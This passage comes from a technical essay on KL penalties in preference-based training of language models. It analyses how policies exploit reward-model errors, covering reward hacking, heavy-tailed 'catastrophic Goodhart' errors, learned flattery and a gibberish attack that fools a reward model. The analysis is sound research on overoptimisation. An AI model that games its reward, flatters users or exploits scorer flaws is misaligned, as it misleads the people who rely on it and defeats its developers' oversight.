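With s = 2, a = 1 and c = 0.2, λ is 0.5 and the best β is 0.4. The policy then stops at a KL divergence of 6.25, with a proxy reward of 5 and a gold reward of 1.25. If λ were 0.25 with the same c, the best β would be 0.8.

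Noise therefore requires a stronger penalty here, in the proportion given by the earlier rule β₀/λ, but only because c is positive. The designer can estimate λ from the reference policy's outputs, but to estimate c she has to observe the true reward further from that policy.

The peak is harder to predict for reinforcement learning. The gold reward in that formula peaks at d = exp(a/c − 1), so if a/c falls from 3 to 2.5, the KL divergence at the peak drops from 55 to 20. A modest error in either constant could lead to a badly chosen penalty.

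Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, locate the peak from data instead. Their method, HedgeTune, uses one sample of outputs with both proxy and true rewards to calculate where further optimisation stops helping. They apply it to best-of-n and to a softer version that chooses among the n answers with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). For the softer version, the best β makes the covariance between the true reward and the proxy score's percentile zero under the resulting policy. This matches the earlier covariance condition for the tilted policy.

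In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy accurate except for the top 5% of its scores, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true reward. From about n = 50, the softer version with a tuned β earned about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with 25% label noise. Tuning found the peak in true reward when there was one. When the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best choice was the reference policy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that some softening is better at each n when the reward model is imperfect, but plain best-of-n is better when it is accurate.

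HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true reward either changes in only one direction or has a single turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score is between the 10th and 50th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then 0.41 at n = 1, 0.09 at n = 10 and 0.68 at n = 200, then approaches 0 as n grows further. A search for a turning point could stop at the wrong one. The theorem's conclusion holds for best-of-n if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises, which may be common but needs checking.

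The same paper describes a way to try different penalty strengths without training a new policy for each. The method draws n as one plus a Poisson-distributed number, then keeps the best of n answers. If the scores are first converted to percentiles, the resulting policy's KL divergence is within 0.007 of that of the tilted policy with the same average score. The best penalty strength may not carry over to a trained policy, though, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise.

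### More preference data

A reward model trained on more comparisons should allow the policy to move further from the reference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) estimates how much further, assuming that true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Under that assumption, M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers. The best of these exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 ln(2M)), so no method can gain more than that. A policy at a KL divergence of K from the reference can gain at most σ√(2K), the limit that Mroueh also derived. The two limits are equal when K is about ln(2M), or somewhat less if only some of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt. The paper therefore recommends a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

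They tested part of this theory with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward grew roughly in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 80.3% for √M. The pattern persisted when noise changed about a third of the labels. These tests measured the height of the peak, so they support the recommended budget only indirectly. The tests also used best-of-n and reweighted samples, without training any policies.

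If the spread of proxy scores stays the same, the β that leads to a KL divergence of K is proportional to 1/√K. Increasing the data 500-fold, the range in this experiment, would then lower β by only 29%. The PAC-Bayes bound for logged decisions has a penalty inversely proportional to the number of records, so the same increase would divide it by 500. The two results concern different problems. Repeated observations can make an estimate very precise, but new comparisons also have to cover more of the answers a policy might give.

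In this theory, exceeding the budget neither helps nor hurts. The proxy is the posterior mean of the true reward given the comparisons, so its scores are already shrunk toward the prior mean, and a policy that optimises them harder never does worse on average. The fall in Gao and colleagues' curves therefore comes from reward models whose scores aren't posterior means.

### Varying β in preference training

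In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied β in a creative-writing task using online DPO, in which the policy writes two stories for each prompt and an AI judge picks the better one. A separate 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the policies on a scale like the one used for chess players.

The highest rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, the weakest penalty tested, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. But the policies trained at 0.1 and 0.002 had moved only a short distance from the reference, with approximate KL divergences of 0.06 and 0.89, and the ratings ended after 260 training steps. A penalty of 0.1 was too strong for that amount of training. The sweep didn't include a penalty that was too weak, so it can't show how weak a penalty can safely be.

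Longer runs at β = 0.02 show that a penalty doesn't always prevent overoptimisation. With a judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. One reason may be that β restrains DPO only weakly when a judge is consistent. If a judge always prefers the same answer in a pair, DPO raises the odds of that answer without limit, whatever β is.

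The penalty didn't reliably preserve variety either. In a run with a judge that gave its verdict without reasoning, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy had the same opening line.

The experiment also gives a reason not to set β from a reward model's accuracy on ordinary text. The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of human stories, but policies trained with them reached a lower peak rating in seven of eight comparisons. In another test, training with a judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than training with a later version that was 82.3% accurate. Estimating λ from the reference policy's outputs has the same weakness, because the errors that matter appear only after the policy has changed.

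The ratings depend on the gold judge, which is from the same model family as the other judges and doesn't reason before giving its verdict. When Raychev and colleagues used a different judge to compare 80 pairs of stories, it picked the policies trained without reasoning 42 times, which is too close to half to confirm that those policies have an advantage.

### Correcting the reward instead

Like shrinkage, some methods for training language models change the scores. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and look for answers that it overrates. They draw many answers to each prompt, typically 64, and take the highest-scoring one. They then adjust the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to an answer from the reference policy, while still requiring it to predict the human comparisons well. This requirement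 limits how far a high score can fall if the comparisons support it, because lowering it would make the predictions worse. The method therefore discounts scores for lack of evidence, as shrinkage does, but without calculating a variance.

They then trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, with and without a KL penalty. A judge model compared the results with summaries written by people. The table shows how often it preferred the policy's summary, with the KL divergence in brackets:

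| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

The reference policy scored 25.6%. With the ordinary reward model, training with the penalty clearly improved on that score, while training without it produced a much worse policy. This is strong evidence that the penalty can protect against overestimated rewards. The comparison doesn't include an unpenalised run stopped early, which might have done as well if Gao and colleagues' result applies here.

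With the pessimistic reward model, the penalty lowered the score. That model already gave doubtful answers lower rewards, so the penalty mostly limited real improvement. Distance from the reference policy alone also predicts overestimation poorly. The unpenalised policy reached a divergence of 114, where the earlier bound would allow an average overestimate of about 15 standard deviations, yet it had the best score in the table.

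The evidence for using one of the two protections is stronger than the evidence for replacing the penalty. The two best results are only 0.6 points apart, and Xu and colleagues compared training with and without a penalty but did not show results for a range of penalty strengths. Their method had a clearer advantage in a second task, continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, where it scored 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty and an ordinary reward model. The true reward in that task came from the same model that had labelled the training data.

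Wang and colleagues correct the reward by hedging against errors in it. Their method, which minimises worst-case regret, reached a higher peak true reward than standard training, whereas maximising the worst-case reward did worse than standard training.

The two robust methods can favor different policies. Suppose three answers score 3, 2.5 and 1, and an adversary can change the scores by a total of 2. To maximize worst-case reward, a policy should give the top two answers 50% each, because the adversary will lower the score of whichever answer is more common. To minimize worst-case regret, it should give them 62.5% and 37.5%. The regret method keeps more probability on the top answer because it also counts the reward lost by choosing that answer less often if its score is right. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, the regret method never yields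 less true reward than the worst-case reward method with the same budget.

During training, the regret method adds a bonus to high-scoring answers that the policy rarely gives. Its allowance for errors in the scores grows with the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy, because scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from it. The method therefore uses KL divergence as a rough measure of uncertainty about the reward and does not penalize it directly.

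The two robust methods peaked at almost the same KL divergence, 32 and 33, and almost the same proxy reward, 2.53 and 2.55. But their true rewards were 1.43 for the regret method and 0.79 for the worst-case method. True reward therefore depends heavily on which outputs a policy moves toward, and neither KL divergence nor proxy reward measures that.

Wang and colleagues call the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge". It limits the damage from a flawed reward by limiting how far the policy can move, but the policy still maximises the same flawed reward within those limits. Their experiment didn't test this view directly, because none of the runs, including those with PPO and GRPO, used a KL penalty. If Gao and colleagues' finding holds for these models, a tuned penalty might have reached roughly the same peak as stopping early. In that case, GRPO's peak of 1.27 without a penalty is a reasonable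 guess for what a penalty could achieve, and the regret method's advantage would be modest.

The benefit also depends on the reward model's accuracy. In the main experiment, the proxy and the gold model agreed on 85.7% of pairs. With a larger proxy that agreed on 95.2%, the methods produced similar results, since there was less error to correct. The policy had only half a billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

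### Why developers still use it

In 2026, training on human preferences still usually included the penalty, even though many developers had dropped it for tasks with automatic checks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the penalty typical and explains that it is used because policies exploit errors in the reward model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) calls it common and lists stable training and fluent text among its purposes. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), a study of how policies exploit reward models, used a penalty of β = 0.005 in training.

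The KL penalty's main advantage is convenience. It requires only the reference policy's probabilities for texts the new policy has already written. It doesn't require several reward models, an estimate of each score's uncertainty or an extra round of reward-model training. The regret method also adds little computation, but its developers used a stronger reward model to set its error allowance and tune its other settings.

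Choosing a good β requires similar evidence. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* checked 10% of training samples with a gold reward model, and a developer who has people do comparable checks could watch for when true reward stops rising. Without such checks, she has to guess. A penalty that is too strong gives up some improvement, as in the creative-writing sweep, but training on an ordinary reward model with no penalty and no stopping rule can leave the policy far worse than it was at the start.

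## Which reward errors can a KL penalty not contain?

In the summarisation experiment, a KL penalty kept the policy better than its starting point despite a flawed reward model. The penalty can do this only if the policy has to move far from the reference before badly overrated outputs dominate its reward. The penalty is small despite a serious error when the error is so large that the policy gains reward from outputs it almost never produces, or when the error affects outputs that the reference policy already produces very often.

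### Heavy-tailed errors

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function e^(−ax) as x grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can't limit the average of a heavy-tailed reward. For any target average reward, however high, and any limit on KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

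The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a threshold t and a constant c, and let p(t) be the probability under the reference policy that an output's error exceeds t. Scale up the probabilities of these outputs so that they add up to c/t, and scale down the rest to make room. The favoured outputs have errors above t, so they contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

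(c/t) · ln[1/p(t)].

As t grows, the favoured outputs become rarer under the reference policy, which raises the logarithm. But the trained policy also has to produce them less often, which lowers c/t. With a heavy tail, ln[1/p(t)] eventually stays below a·t for every positive a, so the divergence eventually falls below a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence approaches zero.

For example, suppose errors follow a Pareto distribution with p(t) = 1/t³ for t ≥ 1. Their standard deviation is only 0.87, so they look harmless in an ordinary sample. With c = 10, the construction gives these policies:

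| t | Outputs with error above t, reference policy | Same, new policy | Rise in average error | KL divergence | Largest possible rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.8 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The last column assumes that true rewards are normal with variance 1 under the reference policy, so their mean can rise by at most √(2KL). More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that the gain in any light-tailed true reward goes to zero as the divergence does. Even with β = 1,000, the KL penalty on the policy in the bottom row is only 0.3, while its reward error is 15 points. Raising c makes the error larger, and raising t as well can keep the divergence as small as before.

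The same construction fails with lighter tails. If p(t) = e^(−t), the divergence approaches c, so each point of error requires about one unit of KL divergence. With standard normal errors, the divergence grows like ct/2 and is about 500 at t = 100.

The result also applies to language models because a policy can produce any distribution over finished texts with the right token probabilities, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues call the failure "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

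If the reward error has a heavy upper tail, the tilted policy doesn't exist, because its normalising constant Z is infinite at every β. So the penalised objective has no maximum, and the Bayesian reading has no posterior. The sub-Gaussian limit on overestimation doesn't apply either. Newer guarantees have the same gap. For example, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

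### Would training find such a policy?

If an objective has no maximum, we can't use it to predict where training will end. Kwa and colleagues stress that their policies are one family of high-scoring policies, not a unique optimum. They think the reward and the KL divergence will more likely both keep growing, in which case the true reward might grow too. They expect worse results when a developer holds the divergence at a fixed target. The error can then grow without limit while the true reward can't, so a policy can gain more by making its rare errors larger than by improving its ordinary answers.

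Training also has to come across the extreme outputs. In the Pareto example, ten million samples from the reference policy would include about ten with errors above 100 and probably none above 1,000. A policy might still reach them gradually, with each update making larger errors more common. One critic argued that developers would easily notice such outputs, because a score of 1,000 stands out in training logs where most scores are near 1. The researchers had written that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the reference by watching its outputs, and they changed "impossible" to "difficult". They worry mainly about future training methods that could teach a policy to seek extreme rewards without ever sampling them where the developer could see.

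A bounded reward rules out the failure. If a cap kept all errors within a range of 10 points, the divergence of 0.0003 in the bottom row could raise the average error by at most 0.12, instead of 15. Every language model's reward is technically bounded, because there are finitely many texts of a given maximum length, but a very high bound offers little protection. When the true reward is heavy-tailed, capping also removes real differences in reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading agent would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if both hit the cap.

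### When a weaker penalty is safe

The Gaussian model is a special case of a theorem by Kwa and colleagues. They proved that weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit if errors and true rewards are independent and light-tailed, and true rewards have no upper limit.

The theorem requires error tails that fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails do, which is a slightly stronger condition than the paper's definition of light tails. Suppose true rewards are standard normal and errors have the exponential tail e^(−t), which counts as light. The tilted policy has a mean error of 2 at β = 2 and 11 at β = 1.1, and at β = 1 it does not exist. Its mean true reward is 1/β, which therefore never reaches 1.

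An upper limit on true reward only limits how much there is to gain, and the theorem's requirement of a continuous score distribution is a technical condition that lets the proof split the outputs at their median score. Independence matters much more. In general, the tilted policy multiplies the share of outputs with true reward R by

exp(R/β) · E[exp(b/β) | R],

where the second factor averages over the errors of those outputs. If errors are independent of true rewards, that factor is the same for every R and cancels. In the earlier counterexample, mediocre outputs had errors with variance 4 and all others had accurate scores. At β = 0.5, the second factor favours mediocre outputs by e⁸, or about 2,981, while the first favours a true reward of 3 over a true reward of 0 by only e⁶, or about 403. That example satisfies every assumption except independence.

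The difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors also appears when outputs are selected by a score threshold, so the problem isn't specific to the KL divergence. Suppose true rewards are standard normal and independent of the errors. With the Pareto errors above, outputs that score over 10 have a mean true reward of 0.31, and those that score over 100 have a mean of 0.03, so very high scores are mostly error. With standard normal errors, outputs that score over 10 have a mean true reward of 5.1, which is half their mean score.

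Bounded rewards don't prevent less extreme failures. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained agents in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with proxy rewards that mixed the true reward with an unrelated one. They varied the optimisation pressure, in one method by changing a bonus for randomness, which acts like a KL penalty toward a uniform policy. In 19.3% of experiments, increasing the pressure past some point lowered the true reward. All the rewards were bounded, so heavy tails can't explain this. At first, similar changes in behaviour raised both the proxy and the true reward, but once the agent had exhausted those, the remaining ways to raise the proxy could lower the true reward.

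### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how slowly a tail falls. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The researchers gave more weight to the Llama results because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than a source of random tokens.

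Samples of this size reveal little about events rarer than one in 10,000, so they also searched for high-scoring texts directly, replacing tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best text they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. Suppose a policy produced it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama. Its KL divergence would be

0.01 × (1,340 + ln 0.01) = 13.35 nats,

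where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. Its average reward would rise by only about 0.026. For the same divergence, a policy could keep just the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own outputs, which would score nearly five standard deviations above average if scores are normal. Kwa and colleagues concluded that current reward models appear light-tailed, though they could search only a minute part of the space of possible texts.

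Newer measurements on ordinary text mostly agree. Li, Qian and Mou (*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, 2026) had a small Llama model complete partial solutions to competition problems and scored the results with Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading open reward model. In two cases with 5,000 samples each, a normal tail fitted the top 20% of scores with R² values of 0.996 and 0.999, and plots of nine further cases looked similar. These R² values are weaker evidence than they seem, because a normal curve fitted to all the scores still reached 0.985 and 0.971 despite visibly missing the scores at the extremes.

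In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) report reward tails ranging from light to heavy across 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each. However, they first scaled rewards to between 0 and 1, and by "heavy" they mean that many responses score close to the maximum, so such a reward can't cause catastrophic Goodhart.

Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) examines the toxicity of text from four language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to change its tail index, a measure of how heavy the tail is, by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Toxicity scores on a 0-to-1 scale appeared to have heavy tails, with indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, but converting the scores to log odds brought the indices close to zero. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues didn't fit a standard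 tail model or check whether their estimates were stable across thresholds, but finds their conclusion consistent with the corrected results.

A stronger search has since found much larger errors than theirs. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 that ranked first on a standard benchmark. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning, but scrambled its tokens in a fixed way before the reward model scored them. The gibberish averaged 33.6 points with one scrambling and 43.8 with another, compared with 17.5 for answers by GPT-5. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so testing the reward model on ordinary or random text would not have revealed the problem.

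These scores don't establish a heavy tail, because that depends on how likely the gibberish is as well as on how high it scores. The researchers used no KL penalty, but we can estimate the effect of one. The text that Kwa and colleagues found added about 10 nats of KL divergence per token. At that rate, 2,048 tokens of gibberish, the maximum length in the attack, would add about 20,000 nats. A gain of 26 points over a good answer would outweigh the resulting penalty only if β were below about 0.0013. Part of the gibberish was repeated fragments, which a language model predicts easily, so the real divergence is probably lower and the critical β higher. Still, a KL penalty of ordinary strength is well suited to keeping out text that the reference policy would almost never write.

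In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how heavy-tailed rewards affect training. Common reward models looked approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the researchers created heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which kept the ranking of answers but stretched the extremes. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a KL penalty at β = 1. With the stretched rewards, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference.

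This collapse probably has a different cause from the one in the theorem. The training algorithm was GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group of eight answers. Rescaling keeps even the most extreme reward below 2.7, so the policy never receives an enormous reward for a rare output. But one extremely high reward can leave the other seven answers with almost the same low reward after rescaling, which discards most of the information about them.

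The same researchers repeated the gibberish attack with a KL penalty, and again the score from the attacked reward model kept rising while another reward model's score rose and then fell. However, the penalty applied to the policy's text before it was scrambled, when it could still be ordinary language and incur little penalty, so the result doesn't show that a KL penalty fails to prevent gibberish in normal training.

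### Are errors heavier-tailed than true rewards?

Rewards based on open-ended results in the world, such as profits, can be heavy-tailed, so the light-tailed scores of today's reward models don't show what will happen with them. When a reader asked in an online discussion of the theorem what happens if true rewards are heavy-tailed as well, one of the researchers replied that almost anything could happen, because KL divergence hardly restricts the average of a heavy-tailed quantity. If errors and true rewards are independent and selection keeps only outputs above a high threshold, whichever has the heavier tail grows without limit as the threshold rises, while the other stays near its average.

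The researcher expected errors to have a heavier tail than true rewards, because measures often fail once people optimise them and systems that exploit a faulty reward often reach very high scores. In practice, errors also depend on true rewards, so the outcome depends on how good the most overrated outputs are, and there is little reason to expect an output overrated by trillions of points to be good. The reader thought both tails were extremely heavy, perhaps about equally so, and concluded that when errors depend on true rewards, the theory can't predict whether optimisation ends well. The researcher allowed that errors might stay smaller than true rewards if the reward model is as capable as the policy and developers keep updating it.

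The theorems can't establish whether a very high score reflects real quality or error, but evidence about the highest-scoring outputs can. On the Skywork reward model, the highest scores found so far belong to worthless text, so at that extreme the score is nearly all error. By contrast, a very high profit figure in audited accounts is more likely to be real.

Heavy tails may also have contributed to the eventual fall in gold reward in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to dependence between errors and true rewards, but they add that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the reward models in those experiments might have had heavier tails than open ones.

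### Bias shared by a whole kind of output

A reward model can also overrate a common kind of output by a modest, constant amount. Zhang and colleagues review evidence that reward models favour overly long answers and flattering ones. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers flatter the user, flattery makes an answer worse by 0.5, and the reward model overrates every flattering answer by 1. Flattery then raises the proxy reward by 0.5, and the tilted policy multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by exp(0.5/β). At β = 0.5, 73% of answers are flattering, whereas accurate scores would give 27%. At β = 5 the share is 52%, and it approaches 50% as β grows. No value of β makes the policy flatter less than the reference policy does, because β changes only how closely the policy follows the reward, not which answers score higher. A large β also suppresses real improvements.

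This bias survives rescoring and averaging, as do other persistent errors that reward models share. Bayesian shrinkage with a single factor λ doesn't remove it either, because it assumes that errors average zero. It reduces flattery's false advantage from 1 to λ and its real disadvantage from 0.5 to λ/2, so flattery stays ahead. The designer has to find out that flattering answers are overrated, for example by having careful evaluators compare them with plain ones, and then subtract the bias from the flattering answers' scores. She can't detect the problem from the size of the KL divergence, which is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for a policy that always flatters.

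## Would a different measure of distance correct noisy rewards better?

No measure of distance from the reference policy would reveal the flattery bias, because flattering answers are common under that policy. However, a penalty on distance can target errors that come from a shortage of data, since these are largest for outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. The KL divergence may be the wrong distance for this purpose, because it rises only with the logarithm of an output's rarity.

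### Noise from scarce data

Suppose a designer collects n noisy ratings of outputs drawn from the reference policy and scores each output by its average rating. Output y gets about n · π_ref(y) ratings. If a single rating has variance s², the error in the score has a variance of about

s² / (n · π_ref(y)).

With 10,000 ratings and s = 1, an output with a reference probability of 10% gets 1,000 ratings and has a standard error of 0.03. An output with a probability of one in 10,000 gets a single rating and has a standard error of 1, about 32 times as large. But ln(1/π_ref), which determines the KL penalty for always producing the output, is only four times as large (9.2 versus 2.3). If true rewards have a prior variance of 1, the shrinkage factor is 0.999 for the common output and 0.5 for the rare one. Rarer outputs have noisier scores here, so a penalty for rarity at least works in the same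 direction as shrinkage.

A real reward model scores an output y by generalising from ratings of similar texts, because the same long text almost never appears twice and the model can't average many ratings of y itself. The relevant probability is therefore the combined probability of all the texts from which it can learn about y.

Training depends on the error in a policy's average score. If the errors are independent, the average score of a policy chosen in advance has variance

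Σ π(y)² · s²/(n · π_ref(y)) = (s²/n) · E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The last factor is an average density ratio, which measures how many times likelier an output is under the new policy than under the reference. It is 1 for the reference policy and 1,000 for a policy that always gives a one-in-a-thousand output. 10,000 ratings are only as informative about that second policy as ten ratings would be about the reference policy.

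### The chi-squared divergence

Training chooses the policy after the scores are known, so the designer needs a limit that holds for every policy. Let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the density ratio and b(y) the reward model's error. Then

E_π[b] = E_ref[w · b] ≤ √E_ref[w²] · √E_ref[b²].

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz: the average product of two quantities is at most the product of their root-mean-square values. This proves the coverage bound that Tang and colleagues use. If the errors average zero under the reference policy, w − 1 can replace w without changing the left-hand side. The first factor is then the square root of

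χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[(w − 1)²] = E_ref[w²] − 1,

which is the chi-squared divergence. Writing D for its square root and ε for the root-mean-square error, the average overestimate is at most εD.

A designer can therefore subtract βD²/2 from the average score instead of β times the KL divergence. Since εD is never more than βD²/2 + ε²/(2β),

E_π[R] ≥ E_π[r] − βD²/2 − ε²/(2β).

The KL penalty has the same guarantee with the sub-Gaussian constant σ in place of ε. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates a one-in-a-million output by 10, the last term of the guarantee at β = 0.1 is 18 with σ and 0.0005 with ε. The chi-squared guarantee also covers heavy-tailed errors with finite variance. But the chi-squared penalty is much harsher. If a policy always gives an output that has a one-in-a-thousand probability under the reference policy, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence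 is 999.

The best policy under the new penalty also has a simple form. At the optimum, shifting a little probability between outputs can't help, so r(y) − β(w(y) − 1) must be equal for all the outputs that the policy still produces. If it still produces all of them, then

π(y) = π_ref(y) · [1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β],

where r̄ is the average score under the reference policy. Probability now rises linearly with the score instead of exponentially. If the bracket is negative for some outputs, the policy drops the lowest-scoring ones and r̄ gives way to another constant.

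In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% and scores of 0, 1 and 2, suppose again that C is really worth 0, so that the expected true reward is the probability of B:

| β | B, KL penalty | C, KL penalty | B, chi-squared penalty | C, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 21.1% | 41.3% | 13.3% |
| 0.5 | 35.0% | 51.7% | 57.5% | 21.5% |
| 0.35 | 21.5% | 75.0% | 71.4% | 28.6% |
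| 0.1 | 0.02% | 99.98% | 41.7% | 58.3% |

The best possible β gives a true reward of 0.40 with the KL penalty and 0.71 with the chi-squared penalty. The example suits the chi-squared penalty because the overrated output is rare. If C's score were accurate, the KL penalty would do better at β = 0.35, with a true reward of 1.72 compared with 1.29 for the chi-squared penalty.

The linear formula also lets the designer predict the gain in true reward without the extrapolation that a KL penalty required. As long as the policy still produces every output, the average score rises by Var(r)/β and the average true reward by Cov(r, R)/β. The gain in true reward divided by the gain in score is therefore exactly the slope from a regression of true reward on score among the reference policy's outputs, which is λ when errors and true rewards are independent. This holds only for modest changes, because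 β must be at least the gap between r̄ and the lowest score. If the lowest score is two standard deviations below the mean, the average score can rise by at most half a standard deviation.

The chi-squared penalty still isn't shrinkage, because w depends only on the score, however noisy that score is.

### Is the KL penalty too weak?

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a different measure would work better. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO so that the implied penalty is β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, so they can still write the reward in terms of w, the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. The reward is β(w + ln w) plus a constant, where DPO has β ln w in place of the first term.

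These two expressions limit how far training can raise the probability of an output. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and R_max. The average of w under the reference policy is 1, so at least one output has w ≤ 1. No other output's reward can exceed that output's by more than R_max, which gives

KL penalty: w ≤ exp(R_max/β)

mixed penalty: w ≤ 1 + R_max/β.

With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the policy can make an output at most about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference policy with the KL penalty, and about 11 times as likely with the mixed penalty. If an output has a reference probability of one in 100,000 and a score of 1, and all others score 0, the KL-penalised policy produces it 18% of the time. With the mixed penalty, its probability can't exceed 0.011%.

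The chi-squared term also gives a guarantee about true reward. Take any comparison policy, and let D now be the square root of its chi-squared divergence. Applying the bounds above to both policies shows that a policy trained with the penalty βD²/2 falls short of the comparison policy by at most

εD + βD²/2 + ε²/(2β).

The first term accounts for the reward model possibly underrating the comparison policy, the second comes from the penalty, and the third is the remaining overestimation. Huang and colleagues' theorem for their mixed penalty has the same three terms, up to constants. By contrast, guarantees for DPO depend on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy DPO might choose.

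The best β is ε/D, which leaves a shortfall of at most 2εD. A designer without a particular comparison policy in mind can set β in proportion to ε. Since ε falls as 1/√n with n comparisons, this gives Huang and colleagues' default of β proportional to 1/√n. For a policy that always gives an answer with a reference probability of one half, D is 1. If ε is 0.1, setting β = 0.1 keeps the shortfall to at most 0.2, and four times as much data would halve ε, β and this bound. For a policy that always gives a one-in-a-thousand answer, D is 31.6 and the bound is 6.3 even with the best β, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

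So this penalty strength grows with the standard deviation of the reward error, whereas β₀/λ grows with its variance. But the theory doesn't give a usable value for β. Its constants grow exponentially with the range of rewards, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best β from data.

### An example with no good β

Huang and colleagues also construct a case where a KL penalty does badly at every β. It has two equally common prompts with four possible answers each. The reference policy gives a safe answer half the time, each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), and a worthless filler answer otherwise. On the first prompt, the safe answer is worth ln 2/(2 ln n), or 0.038 for n = 10,000, and the others are worth 0. On the second, the safe answer is worth 0.5, one rare answer is worth 1, and the other is worth 0.

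For large n, there is about a 37% chance that the training data contain neither rare answer to the second prompt. The reward model then has no basis for identifying the good one. Suppose it picks the wrong one, scores the good one at 0, and gets everything else right.

On the second prompt, the KL-penalised policy is more likely to give the overrated answer than the safe one if exp(0.5/β) exceeds n, which for n = 10,000 means a β below 0.054. Any β above 0.054 is too large for the first prompt, where the safe answer's advantage is so small that the policy then gives it less than two thirds of the time.

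With n = 10,000 comparisons, the best β leaves the KL-penalised policy 0.013 short of a policy that always gives the safe answer. With a million comparisons the shortfall is still 0.0057, because it shrinks only as fast as 1/ln n. The mixed penalty with β = 1/√n has a shortfall of 0.0025 with 10,000 comparisons and 0.00006 with a million.

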